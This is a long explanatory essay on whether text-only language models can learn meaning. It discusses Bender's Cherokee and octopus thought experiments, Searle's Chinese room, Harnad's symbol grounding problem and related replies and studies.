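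These results don't show that text alone is enough, because both leading models had also learned from images. All the open models did worse than people. Qwen 3, which takes only text, averaged 1.58, and its sister model with vision averaged 1.99, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) suggests more clearly that training on images helps. It describes a puzzle that lists which dots in a grid to join with lines. Language-only models failed it, while some models trained on images solved it even when given it in words. But the models also differ in size and other training, so the cause remains uncertain.

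### Training changes the embeddings

Before training, the rows of the embedding table usually contain random numbers, so the row for "tree" is no closer to the row for "pine" than to the row for "Tuesday". Training then adjusts each row to reduce the loss:

new row = old row − η × (∂loss / ∂row)

The term in brackets measures how the loss would change if each number in the row changed slightly, and η is a small step size. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row doesn't affect the model's predictions, so the term is zero and the row doesn't change.

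Valid UTF-8 never contains the bytes C0, C1 or F5 to FF, but a vocabulary with all 256 bytes still has a row for each of these 13. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the rows in four models. In each model, the 13 rows for these bytes were still at or near their untrained size or had merely shrunk, while every other byte above 7F had a row as large as those of well-trained tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, rows that no text could reach had a typical size of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. A row's size indicates that training on text has changed it, but not what the row has come to represent.

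The rows for single bytes also show why the input is a poor guide to what happens in later layers. Each letter in ᏣᎳᎩ begins with the byte E1, which also begins Burmese, Georgian, Amharic and Khmer letters. Because 4,096 code points share this first byte, its row can't represent anything specific to Cherokee. Later layers have to combine it with the next two bytes to distinguish *tsa* from a Khmer letter, and then combine several letters to distinguish one Cherokee word from another. For a common English word, the first lookup retrieves a row that training has adjusted over millions of occurrences.

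Biewald's first look at a Cherokee page therefore corresponds best to an untrained model. A trained model is more like someone who has studied such pages for a very long time. Researchers have found features inside some models that respond to the same content in different languages, so some critics object that arguments from unreadable text are made at the wrong level of analysis. Neither the workings of tokens and embeddings nor the fact that the input is a list of arbitrary numbers settles whether a trained model has access to meaning.

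### Which models the comparison still fits

GPT-3 and the original BERT fit Bender's description, since both take only text and learned by predicting it. Many of today's open models also fit it before they receive any training beyond prediction. Developers often release these versions as "base" models.

Other current models, such as GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1, take only text but were trained on more than text prediction. The Cherokee page is still a fair picture of their input, but developers also rewarded them for correct or useful answers. The equivalent in Biewald's example would be someone who writes Cherokee sentences and is told which ones were good.

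The leading models have moved further from the text-only case. The most capable systems learn from human preferences as well as text, as Cheng and Cotterell note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (2026), and the leading models also accept images. Writers sometimes overlook this. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026), for example, calls GPT-4o a text-only model although it accepts images.

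A model that also takes images still receives typed words as token numbers. McCarty and Morales describe a common method in which developers first train a language model on text. They then train a second network to convert pictures into lists of numbers of the same kind as the word embeddings, and continue training both together. This training can connect the word "apple" with photographs of apples.

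This may make less difference for Cherokee than for English, because far fewer pictures on the web have Cherokee captions. However, a model that takes images gets tokens when someone pastes in the text of a Cherokee newspaper, but gets the shapes on the page, as Biewald would, when someone uploads a scan.

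## The argument stated, and Searle's Chinese room

When people on Twitter told Bender that language models understand language, her answer, as she recalled it on Gradient Dissent, was "No, they're not. They can't possibly be." That is a much stronger claim than that a model's input resembles a page of Cherokee. She did not spell out for Biewald how to get from the page to the "can't", but an argument that fits her remarks runs like this:

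1. Someone who sees only Cherokee text, and does not know the language, does not get the meaning of the text.
2. A text-only language model stands to its training text as that person stands to the Cherokee text.
3. More text of the same kind adds only more form.
4. Therefore a text-only language model has no access to the meaning of its training text, however much of it there is.

Anyone can check premise 1 with a page in a language they have never learned. Biewald might recognise a Cherokee recipe by its layout, but he would not know what any sentence meant. The premise holds for someone who only looks at the page, but it is less obvious for someone who studies Cherokee text for years.

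Premise 2 rests on the fact that models receive text as token numbers, without definitions or pictures. A model has less to work with than Biewald because it lacks the shapes of the letters and his knowledge of documents. But it also has a large advantage, because a training program corrects its guesses billions of times, while nobody corrects Biewald's guesses about the next Cherokee character.

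Premise 3 is true by definition if "form" is used in Bender and Koller's sense. A second Cherokee book, or a millionth, then adds only more form. Bender told Biewald that "if you just have form, it's not going to give you that information". In van Duijn and colleagues' summary of the view, a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, "no matter how large it becomes".

The conclusion also depends on the claim that no amount of form is good enough evidence for working out meaning. The definition doesn't establish this, because one thing can be evidence for another that is quite unlike it. A telescope collects only light, however long the exposure, yet astronomers know from starlight which elements the stars contain. A defender of Bender can reply that they identified those elements only because chemists had heated samples on Earth and recorded the light they gave off. Helium is a partial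 exception. Astronomers noticed its yellow line in sunlight in 1868, and some inferred a new element and named it, 27 years before anyone had a sample. They knew that something was there and how to detect it, but not much else. The definition of form doesn't settle whether a learner with only the patterns in text is in a similar position, or in a better or worse one.

### From the page to the trained model

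The Cherokee example makes it easy to draw conclusions about long training from a glance at a page, about the information in the text from a reader's experience, and about the trained system from a model's input. Each of these inferences needs its own support.

Biewald would look at the page for only a minute, and a language model also does badly at first. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) describe its first predictions as "essentially no better than chance". Every learner fails to understand at first, including a child who later speaks perfect Cherokee, so this failure is poor evidence of what long study would achieve. As a further part of her case, Bender asked Biewald whether he could learn Thai from a library that held only Thai books. He said "I think so", and she disagreed, although they had agreed about the page.

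Bender's example concerns "that experience of looking at it", but a page can be full of information even if it means nothing to the person looking at it. A commenter called B333, quoted in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, points out that "The man rode the horse" is more likely than the same sentence with its two nouns swapped, since people ride horses and horses don't ride people. If someone replaced every word with a coloured dot, the sentences would mean nothing to a reader, but one order of dots would still be more common than the other.

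B333 is right that raw text carries traces of the world in this way. But the person looking at the dots could not tell from this one difference that it had to do with riding, because "The man ate the apple" is also much more common than its reverse. Other sentences would rule out the apple, since people feed horses and don't feed apples, and a very large collection would rule out much more. Whether it would rule out everything except riding is a harder question, and the answer doesn't depend on how the dots look to a person.

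Millière and Buckner most directly attack the inference from input to trained system. They describe a "Redescription Fallacy", in which a critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as next-token prediction or linear algebra, and concludes that it cannot have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is a collection of firing neurons. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly grants that engineers train these models to predict tokens but denies that this fully explains what the models do.

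Bender's argument does not quite commit this fallacy. She objects to what the model learns from, not to its being statistical. In the interview she allowed that a voice assistant that sets a timer on request "has understood", to a certain extent, because its training connected language to something outside language. Still, the Cherokee page is evidence only about training data. Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about a model: its architecture, learning objective, size, training data, behaviour, and internal representations and computations. They argue that the first four are often not enough to settle what it can do.

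Good behaviour is not enough to show intelligence either. Millière and Buckner recall a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now usually called Blockhead, which looks up every reply in an enormous store of answers its programmers prepared. It converses like an adult human, but philosophers generally agree that it is not intelligent. A language model that only repeated its training data would be a Blockhead. Millière and Buckner think models do more than this, but they want evidence from inside the models to show it.

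A gap in the argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues judged it "by no means obvious" that models of this kind could ever achieve understanding, but said they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a sceptical argument that does not depend on the analogy with an unreadable page. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If this is correct, a model's sentences are meaningless even if the model has extracted all the information in its training text.

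### Searle in the room

The best-known argument similar to the Cherokee example is the Chinese room. Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give such answers because their programmers had given them general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that a program like this literally understands the story.

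Searle tested the idea by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not even sure he could tell it from Japanese. To him the characters are "just so many meaningless squiggles". He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. All the rules identify characters only by their shapes.

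Unlike him, the people outside know that the first batch holds background information about restaurants, the second is a story, and the third is a set of questions about it. They call the English rules "the program" and the characters he hands back "answers to the questions". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

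The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, and he answers those as well as any other English speaker. From the outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good. But he can tell that a story is about a man and a hamburger only when he reads it in English. Since he has everything a program could give him and still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

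Searle grades his own languages much as Bender graded Biewald's. He understands stories in English, less well in French, still less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He needs only English and Chinese for his argument, because he holds that a computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his German. His wording a decade later, in Scientific American (1990), is even closer to hers. There he began the thought experiment with "Consider a language you don't understand", and gave the sample rule of taking a squiggle-squiggle sign from one basket and putting it next to a squoggle-squoggle sign from another.

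Searle also gave the argument a general form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* takes from a 1984 book. Its premises are that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, that minds have contents, or semantics, and that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Searle concludes that programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds. The Chinese room supports the third premise, which plays roughly the same role in his argument as the gap between form and meaning plays in Bender's.

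### What the Cherokee reader cannot do

Both examples put a person in front of characters they can't read. The examples differ in what that person can do, and a trained language model differs from both.

| | Biewald with Cherokee pages | Searle in the room | A trained text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What guides the response | nothing | a complete set of rules in English | parameters |
| Where that guidance comes from | – | programmers | training on text |
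| Good answers in the language | no | yes, like a native speaker's | often |

Searle's example separates understanding from performance by supposing that his answers in Chinese are perfect and asking whether anything is still missing. Biewald, who could not answer a single question in Cherokee, lacks both the skill and the understanding, so his case cannot show that someone with the skill would still lack understanding. The room is therefore the closer comparison for a model that already writes good answers. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) calls the room "much like our current language models".

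The room is less like a language model in where its rules come from. People who knew about restaurants wrote that knowledge into Schank's programs by hand, so any understanding that went into the rule book was human, whereas a language model's parameters come from training on text. The room leaves out learning, as Bender noted when she contrasted it with her octopus. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) observes that the man inside "has no chance of learning Chinese". The Cherokee page also leaves out learning, but Stevan Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, at least tries to learn the language.

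The phrase "shuffling symbols" also makes the room's rules sound simpler than they would have to be. A Chinese speaker outside could ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the rule book would have to handle arbitrary numbers, so it can't be a list of questions and answers. It has to contain a method of addition, and the room is therefore not a Blockhead. By following that method, Searle would produce the Chinese for 12,390 without knowing that he had done a sum.

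Bender and Searle disagree about what would help a system understand language. Bender suggested giving it pictures, other sensors or the chance to ask people questions. Searle considered a similar proposal, the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He answered that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the limbs, but he would not know this and would understand no more than before. Anyone who accepts the Cherokee argument for Searle's reasons should therefore expect training on images to make no difference to understanding, while Bender's reasons allow for a large difference.

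### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle is that although the man in the room understands no Chinese, the whole system he is part of does. That system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. Then "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some of Searle's critics had suggested that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He also argued that if the right input,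 output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand too, since one can also describe it as processing information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several answers to this. Jack Copeland argues that something inside the man's head could understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as parts of our brains solve the equations for catching a cricket ball even though we don't know how to solve them. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man to someone with multiple personalities, one of whom speaks only English and the other only Chinese. John Haugeland argues that the man merely carries out the operations that make up another mind, so his own ignorance is irrelevant.

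Cole adds a detail missing from Searle's restaurant stories. Suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers do not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is evidently not Searle, and asking him is a poor way to find out whether anyone does.

These replies show that the memorising argument is not a proof. It depends on a step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands", and the cricket ball is a counterexample to that kind of step. Alan Turing's chess program raises the same difficulty. Turing wrote it as instructions for a person to follow on paper. Someone who had never heard of chess could make good moves by following them, yet it would be odd to insist that no chess was being played. Searle could answer that only onlookers make it chess, since he held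 that the meaning in a computer's symbols comes entirely from the people who program and use it.

But the replies don't show that the system understands Chinese. Searle objected that his opponents' only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem was that the answers were good, when the dispute was about whether good answers are enough. Harnad agrees that Searle's argument defeats the systems reply. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* attributes the deadlock to a missing definition, since both sides argue about who understands without saying what understanding is.

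Some critics think Searle was right about the programs of his day but wrong about later ones. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* holds that his phrase "only a syntax but no semantics" arguably fitted the AI of 1980 but does not fit large language models, because they connect words to meaning. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar distinction in 1990 between programs that follow rules for symbols and networks that work more like brains. Searle meant his argument to cover both, because he thought a person could carry out "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer" without understanding anything. To refute him, his critics have to show that the connections inside a program amount to semantics, not just that the program is better than earlier ones.

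Asking the models whether they understand language is no help. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's contributor asked ChatGPT in 2024, it replied that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it.

### Resch and Swobe on the Cherokee example

Two members of extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in transhumanism, argued about the Cherokee example in March 2023. Gordon Swobe had sided with Bender in *Bender's Octopus* (2023), arguing that language models "lack referents", meaning things in the world that their words refer to. In Swobe's reading, quoted in another message in *Bender's Octopus*, Bender does not deny that ChatGPT can write sensible sentences, but argues that it doesn't know what any of the words mean.

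When Swobe shared the interview, Jason Resch replied with eight numbered objections (Resch 2023, in *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics (video interview)*). In the second, he argued that the Cherokee comparison repeats Searle's mistake by looking at the computer "only at the lowest level". He said that anything a computer does can be described as symbol manipulation, but so can what neurons do, so the description does not rule out understanding at a higher level.

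Resch later suggested that the layers of a language model might resemble those of an image-recognition network, where early layers respond to edges, later ones to shapes, and still later ones to parts and whole objects. In Resch's account, a language model's lowest layer gets only characters or tokens, the next picks out words, and further layers deal with phrases, sentences and paragraphs. Real models are less tidy, but Resch's main point stands because only the first step of processing deals with token numbers.

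Swobe answered that sequences of characters "in no possible way contain the seeds of their meanings", and gave as evidence that languages use different words, in different alphabets, for the same thing. Swobe held that whatever emerges from a system must already be hidden in what the system starts from. Chess strategy emerges from the rules of chess because it follows from them, but no meaning follows from strings of characters. Swobe did not put the point in terms of levels, but it applies to all of them, because higher layers have only the characters to work on. Swobe wrote that there is "no grounding" and "no Rosetta Stone", since other words cannot explain a word if they have no meanings either.

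The evidence from different languages is weak. It shows that nobody could tell from ᎩᎦᎨ alone that the word means "red", but, as Resch pointed out, this doesn't mean that thousands of sentences containing the word would be equally uninformative. Resch described how a learner might begin with sentences such as "a cat is a mammal", "a turkey is a bird" and "a cat has whiskers". From enough of these it could build a classification, with cats among the mammals and mammals among the animals, "even if it doesn't at this stage know what a cat is".

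That last admission concedes a lot to Swobe. The classification would be just as accurate with nonsense words in place of "cat" and "whiskers", and Resch does not explain when the learner would find out what a cat is. Asked in effect how understanding starts from nothing, Resch wrote, "This I have difficulty with, because I don't know."

Resch's other examples have a similar limit. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human from the rules alone, and Resch asked what "understand" could mean if AlphaZero does not understand chess. But chess differs from language, because its rules contain everything that matters about a bishop, while the grammar of "hamburger" leaves out most of what matters about a hamburger. Resch also argued that a Thai library must contain information that a reader could discover, because a program like WinZip could shrink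 the files, perhaps from 1,000 gigabytes to 200. Compression does prove that the text has patterns, but it doesn't prove that they are about anything, since a picture of wallpaper can be compressed too and its patterns have no subject.

A stronger example is an early version of GPT-4 that, according to Resch, had learned from text alone. Given a description in words of how the rooms of a house were connected, it could draw the layout. Resch took this as proof that GPT-4 had solved the grounding problem. The drawing is good evidence that the model can build a structure that matches the one described, which Biewald could never do from a description in Cherokee. But someone can have a map with the right connections and still not know what a room is.

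Swobe did not dispute that models build "internal models of reality", and objected only when Resch called them "mental". By the end, the two agreed that a trained model contains far more than a list of characters. This establishes Resch's criticism that the Cherokee example describes the input, and that nobody can tell from it what the trained system has or lacks. It does not establish that the system understands. Swobe established that extra layers do not add a new source of information. If the training text as a whole leaves open what a word refers to, further processing of that text cannot settle it. But Swobe assumed that the text does leave this open.

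Swobe and Resch also discovered that they were partly arguing about consciousness. Swobe defined understanding as involving "the capacity to consciously hold something in mind", and Resch accepted the definition but was willing to credit language models with consciousness. This standard is much stricter than Bender's. A voice assistant that sets a timer meets hers, but Swobe says it "understands" only in scare quotes. The Cherokee example can't illustrate a failure to understand that comes from lacking consciousness, because Biewald is conscious and lacks a dictionary. If a model's trouble is that it isn't conscious, even an illustrated Cherokee dictionary would not help it.

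## Learning with nothing but text: the dictionary, the library and the octopus

Unlike the Cherokee example, other thought experiments give the learner unlimited time and a great deal of text, but still only text. One learner has a dictionary, another has a national library, and the best known is an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. His sample entry defined the Chinese word for "zebra" as a horse with stripes. A reader who knows none of the characters learns from this entry only that some characters go with others, and looking up "horse" leads to more characters. Harnad called the process a merry-go-round because it never comes "to a halt on what anything meant".

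Harnad thought that learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult but not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient languages and secret codes manage "something very like this", because they have a first language and know about the world. They also count how often words occur, and guess what an ancient people or an enemy government would have been writing about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would have none of this to draw on. Harnad thought that would be impossible, and that the learner's position would be closer to that of a program that only manipulates symbols.

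He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding a word means connecting it to something that is not a word, such as the sight of a horse. The problem is how a system that contains only symbols could do this.

In a footnote, Harnad added that the whole of Chinese literature would help the learner no more than the dictionary, but he gave no separate argument for this. The footnote has become important because language models learn mostly from running text. His merry-go-round argument is about definitions, and a novel rarely defines "horse". But its characters saddle horses, feed them and fall off them, and a learner might get something from those patterns that a dictionary entry does not provide.

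Harnad treated Searle's Chinese room as another example of the same problem. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad, unlike Searle, attacked only symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. A neural network would learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input. The system could then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new word would inherit their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one from the definition.

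Harnad's criticism may still apply to a language model, even though it is a neural network. The networks in his proposal help because they receive something other than symbols, while a text-only model's network receives token numbers. If Harnad's footnote is right, such a model is still on the merry-go-round, moving from one meaningless symbol to another.

### How few words define the rest

The merry-go-round also raises the question of how many words someone would need to know already to learn all the others by looking them up. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) posed this question, and Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, answered it for four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014).

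They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. Here is a made-up dictionary of seven words:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse with stripes |
| horse | pony that is not little |
| pony | small horse |
| small | little |
| little | small |
| stripe | line |
| line | stripe |

If a dictionary defines "horse" using "pony" and "pony" using "horse", a reader who knows none of its words can't learn what either one means. Every dictionary that defines all the words it uses must contain such circles. It has a finite number of words, so a reader who keeps looking up words from each definition eventually returns to one they have already looked up.

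Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a set of words a grounding set if someone who knows those words can learn all the others from their definitions, in the right order. A set is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If the reader knows no word in some circle, each word in it depends on another unknown word, so the reader can't learn any of them. In the small dictionary, "horse", "small" and "stripe" are enough. The reader can learn "little" from "small", "pony" from "small" and "horse", "line" from "stripe", and "zebra" from "horse" and "stripe". There are three separate circles, so two words would not be enough, but eight different sets of three would work.

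For real dictionaries, the researchers first removed every word that appears in no definition, such as "zebra" here, and repeated this until nothing more would go. They called what remained the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest grounding set:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
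| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words. They are hard to find, and for the two large dictionaries, several days of computing produced only near-minimum sets. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited English vocabulary, and their publishers meant to define every word using about 2,000 common ones. Neither dictionary kept strictly to its list, but fewer than a quarter as many words would have been enough.

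These figures are probably too low for a real learner, because the study used only the most common meaning of each word and left out grammatical words such as "if" and "is". A learner who ignored the "not" in the definition of "horse" would think horses were little ponies. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that a grounding set is enough in principle but not necessarily in practice.

Even so, Biewald could in principle learn the rest of Cherokee from a Cherokee–Cherokee dictionary if he knew the grammar and a few hundred well-chosen words. This result doesn't help a learner who knows no words, but it covers only learning from definitions, so it doesn't show that such a learner could never learn the language. Bender's library is about whether anyone could get those few hundred words from text in some other way.

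### Bender's Thai library

On Gradient Dissent, Bender described to Biewald a library that is "the Thai equivalent of the Library of Congress" but has no dictionaries from Thai into English, French or Chinese. Biewald thought he could learn Thai there, but he noticed a complication: "I have a language already." When Bender asked what his first step would be, he could not name one.

He asked instead how people had learned to read hieroglyphs. Bender credited the Rosetta Stone, which carried the same text in Greek, a language scholars could read. Without something similar, she said, a reader could only count words and guess, for instance, that one of them is an article like "the".

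Bender had thought of better answers to her own question. Biewald could learn words from the pictures in an illustrated encyclopedia. Or he could find a translation of *Curious George*, an American children's book about a monkey, recognize it by its cover, and use what he remembered of the story. Bender said that these would work, and that "once you have a foothold, you can build on it", but that they bring in "external things".

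This answer would be true by definition if anything that worked counted as external for that reason. Bender's examples avoid this problem because each uses something that a Thai text does not contain: pictures, a story remembered in English, or Greek. Anyone can count words with the text alone, but the count gives only numbers. A reader who takes a frequent short word for an article is relying on what they know of other languages, and would be wrong in Thai, which has no articles. They would also have to divide the unspaced text into words before counting them.

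Biewald would bring English, Japanese and an adult's knowledge of the world to the library, which puts him in the position Harnad called difficult. A model trained only on Thai text would be in the one Harnad called impossible, so even if a person learned Thai in the library, that would not show that a model could. A person's failure would also prove little about a model, because nobody lives long enough to read as much as a model does.

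The library also differs from the text that developers use, which usually includes many languages, along with translations, bilingual dictionaries and captions that describe pictures. For a model trained on the web, the translations are like Rosetta Stones, except that at first it can't read any of the languages on them. It can use them to match Thai words with English ones, but the matches alone don't show what either word refers to. What the model learned from English text may then help it with Thai, but the dispute then becomes whether it understands English. The thought experiment doesn't cover models that also learn from images, because the images serve the same purpose as the illustrated encyclopedia.

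### The octopus on the cable

A human in a library knows too much to stand in for a language model. In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller chose an octopus that is highly intelligent but has never lived on land. They first considered a dolphin. Bender told Biewald that they switched because octopuses are more entertaining and a dolphin's surroundings are closer to a person's.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on neighbouring islands. They send each other messages in Morse code over a telegraph cable that earlier inhabitants left between the islands. A deep-sea octopus, O, finds the cable and feels the pulses. Bender and Koller allow O as much intelligence, time and memory as it needs, so it becomes very good at predicting what comes next. One day O is lonely, so it cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

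O can manage small talk, because pleasantries follow patterns and not much depends on the reply. Even an odd answer might pass, since B could just be joking. Then A builds a coconut catapult and asks what happened when B built one. O has no experience of coconuts or rope and cannot tell that the message is about them, so it replies with something like "Very cool invention. Great job." Finally, a bear attacks A, who has two sticks and asks for help. O is "utterly useless", in Bender's words, and A would discover the deception if A survived. Bender and Koller gave the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its answers used words from the right topic but would not have helped anybody.

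Bender attributes O's earlier success to A's willingness to make sense of the messages. O has learned patterns in how the pulses follow one another but nothing about what they mean. Bender told the same story and drew the same conclusion in her February 2026 lecture.

Biewald was not convinced. He had learned much of his mathematics through words, about things he had never seen. He had also once graded the work of mathematics students who had been blind from birth, and had the impression that they were visualising things. He asked whether O could work out what a catapult does if it listened for long enough. Bender agreed that people learn from language about things outside their experience. A sighted person can learn what life is like for a blind person by reading what blind people write. But she said people can do this because they already have a language, and O "never got that initial grounding".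 Harnad's zebra illustrates the same idea, since the definition is useful only to someone who can already recognise horses and stripes.

The story includes a prediction that A will detect O's deception and a conclusion that O understands nothing. The conclusion could be true even if the prediction is wrong, because an octopus that had read more might fool A for life and still have learned only better patterns.

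### Replies to the octopus

Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson dispute the prediction in *The Singleton Fallacy*. They agree that an octopus that knew only A and B's conversations could not cope with a new situation. But they think that if O had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years, it could say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears. They concede that it would not recognise a real bear, and that a language model by itself could not carry out an instruction in the physical world, however much text it had read.

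They were right about the bear, since a current chatbot gives sensible advice when asked how to fend one off with two sticks. This is not a clean test, because the web is full of advice about bears and now has plenty of discussion of the octopus. Most chatbots have also learned from people's ratings, and many from pictures. Still, Bender and Koller expected A's emergency to distinguish a reader of text from a human being, and it no longer does.

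The catapult question is a better choice. A asked what happened when B built one, and a chatbot has not built one, so it must either say so or make something up. But this shows only that the chatbot has no catapult, since a person on an island without coconuts would also have no results to report and would still understand the question.

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, make a related objection to using the story as a test. O might understand language and still fail to pass for B. People sometimes fail such tests too. Judges in the Loebner competition, a contest modelled on Turing's test, took a human for a machine because the person wrote long, informative and well-written paragraphs. B might not know how to fight a bear either. Sugawara and Tsugita add that nobody can prove there is a question that O is bound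 to fail.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a pure language model could not learn arithmetic. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) notes that language models have since learned to add whole numbers. GPT-3, released the same year as the octopus paper, could already add two-digit numbers. Arithmetic is easy to learn from text alone because a large enough collection of sums contains everything that matters about addition. A model could learn to follow "three plus five equals" with "eight" and never connect "three" with three coconuts. Bender and Koller may still be right about meaning, but they inferred from the lack of meaning in text that a model would be unable to do certain things, and they were wrong about arithmetic as well as the bear.

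Bender denies that O understands, whether or not it is caught. In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2024), she considers which machines can recognise what a person is trying to convey. She allows that a calculator can to a limited extent, because it can take a key press as a wish to know the answer to a sum. She says a virtual assistant can too, within its range of actions, but that ChatGPT can't.

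Sahlgren and Carlsson had earlier derived almost the same ranking from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and used it to argue against the definition. They wrote that, by this definition, a scripted program that books restaurant tables would understand language more fully than a model that comes close to human scores in reading comprehension. They called the comparison nonsensical because the two systems do different jobs and no single scale of understanding covers both. Bender accepts a ranking of this kind because, in her view, the booking program links words to tables and the chatbot does not. The two sides agree about what the systems do but disagree about what "understand" should mean, so no new result about bears will settle the matter.

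### Could the octopus work it out?

Guerzhoy, who teaches computer science at the University of Toronto, argues that O could do more than keep up the pretence. On this view, O is like a scientist with puzzling data. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets for centuries before they knew why the planets moved as they do. O could likewise consider possible stories about the world above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy points out that without this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, O would have a practically infinite number of theories to choose from.

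A simpler model can predict less accurately, as Guerzhoy's own example shows. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths until their predictions were good. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and still used epicycles, because a model without them would have been much simpler but would have predicted worse. So a learner can predict well for a long time with the wrong idea of what produces the data. The astronomers at least knew that their numbers recorded the positions of lights in the sky, whereas O has to discover that the pulses are about anything.

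Guerzhoy suggests some places where O might begin. O lives in the same sea that A and B talk about, so it might notice that certain words turn up when the tide changes, or that the messages differ between night and day. From tides it might work its way up to conversations about physics. This is ingenious, but it supports Bender's argument more than it weakens it. O feels the tide directly, so the tide would help it as *Curious George* would help someone in the library, whereas a text-only model has nothing outside the text to learn from.

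Guerzhoy recognises this and calls it "cheating". Another suggestion is that O might start from constants such as π and the gravitational constant G. This would work best for π, whose digits are the same for everyone. An octopus that had done some geometry could find the number in A and B's messages and realise that they were talking about circles, but it would be relying on geometry it already knew. Bender and Koller's octopus, like Biewald in the library, had experience of the world before it encountered the text. A language model starts with random numbers, and everything it later knows about circles has to come from its training data.

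Guerzhoy concludes only that O may be able to learn science from the cable, and that if it can't, nobody has given a clear reason why. Both thought experiments are open to this criticism. They illustrate that a learner needs a starting point, but rely on the reader to agree that text cannot supply one. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard disagrees, and argues that the overall pattern of the words might match the pattern of things closely enough to supply it.

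### What children get besides words

Every child learns a first language without already having one, so Harnad's "impossible" task must be possible for a learner with a child's resources. Supporters of language models sometimes point to children as proof that exposure to language is enough, but Bender replies that children get much more than exposure.

In her account, the main thing children get is joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each is aware of what the other is attending to. She told Biewald that children learn words when their caregivers notice what has caught the child's attention, attend to it too, and supply the word. If a toddler stares at a dog and a parent looks over and says "dog", the child has good evidence that the parent is using the word for the animal. O, by contrast, is "just getting the words going by".

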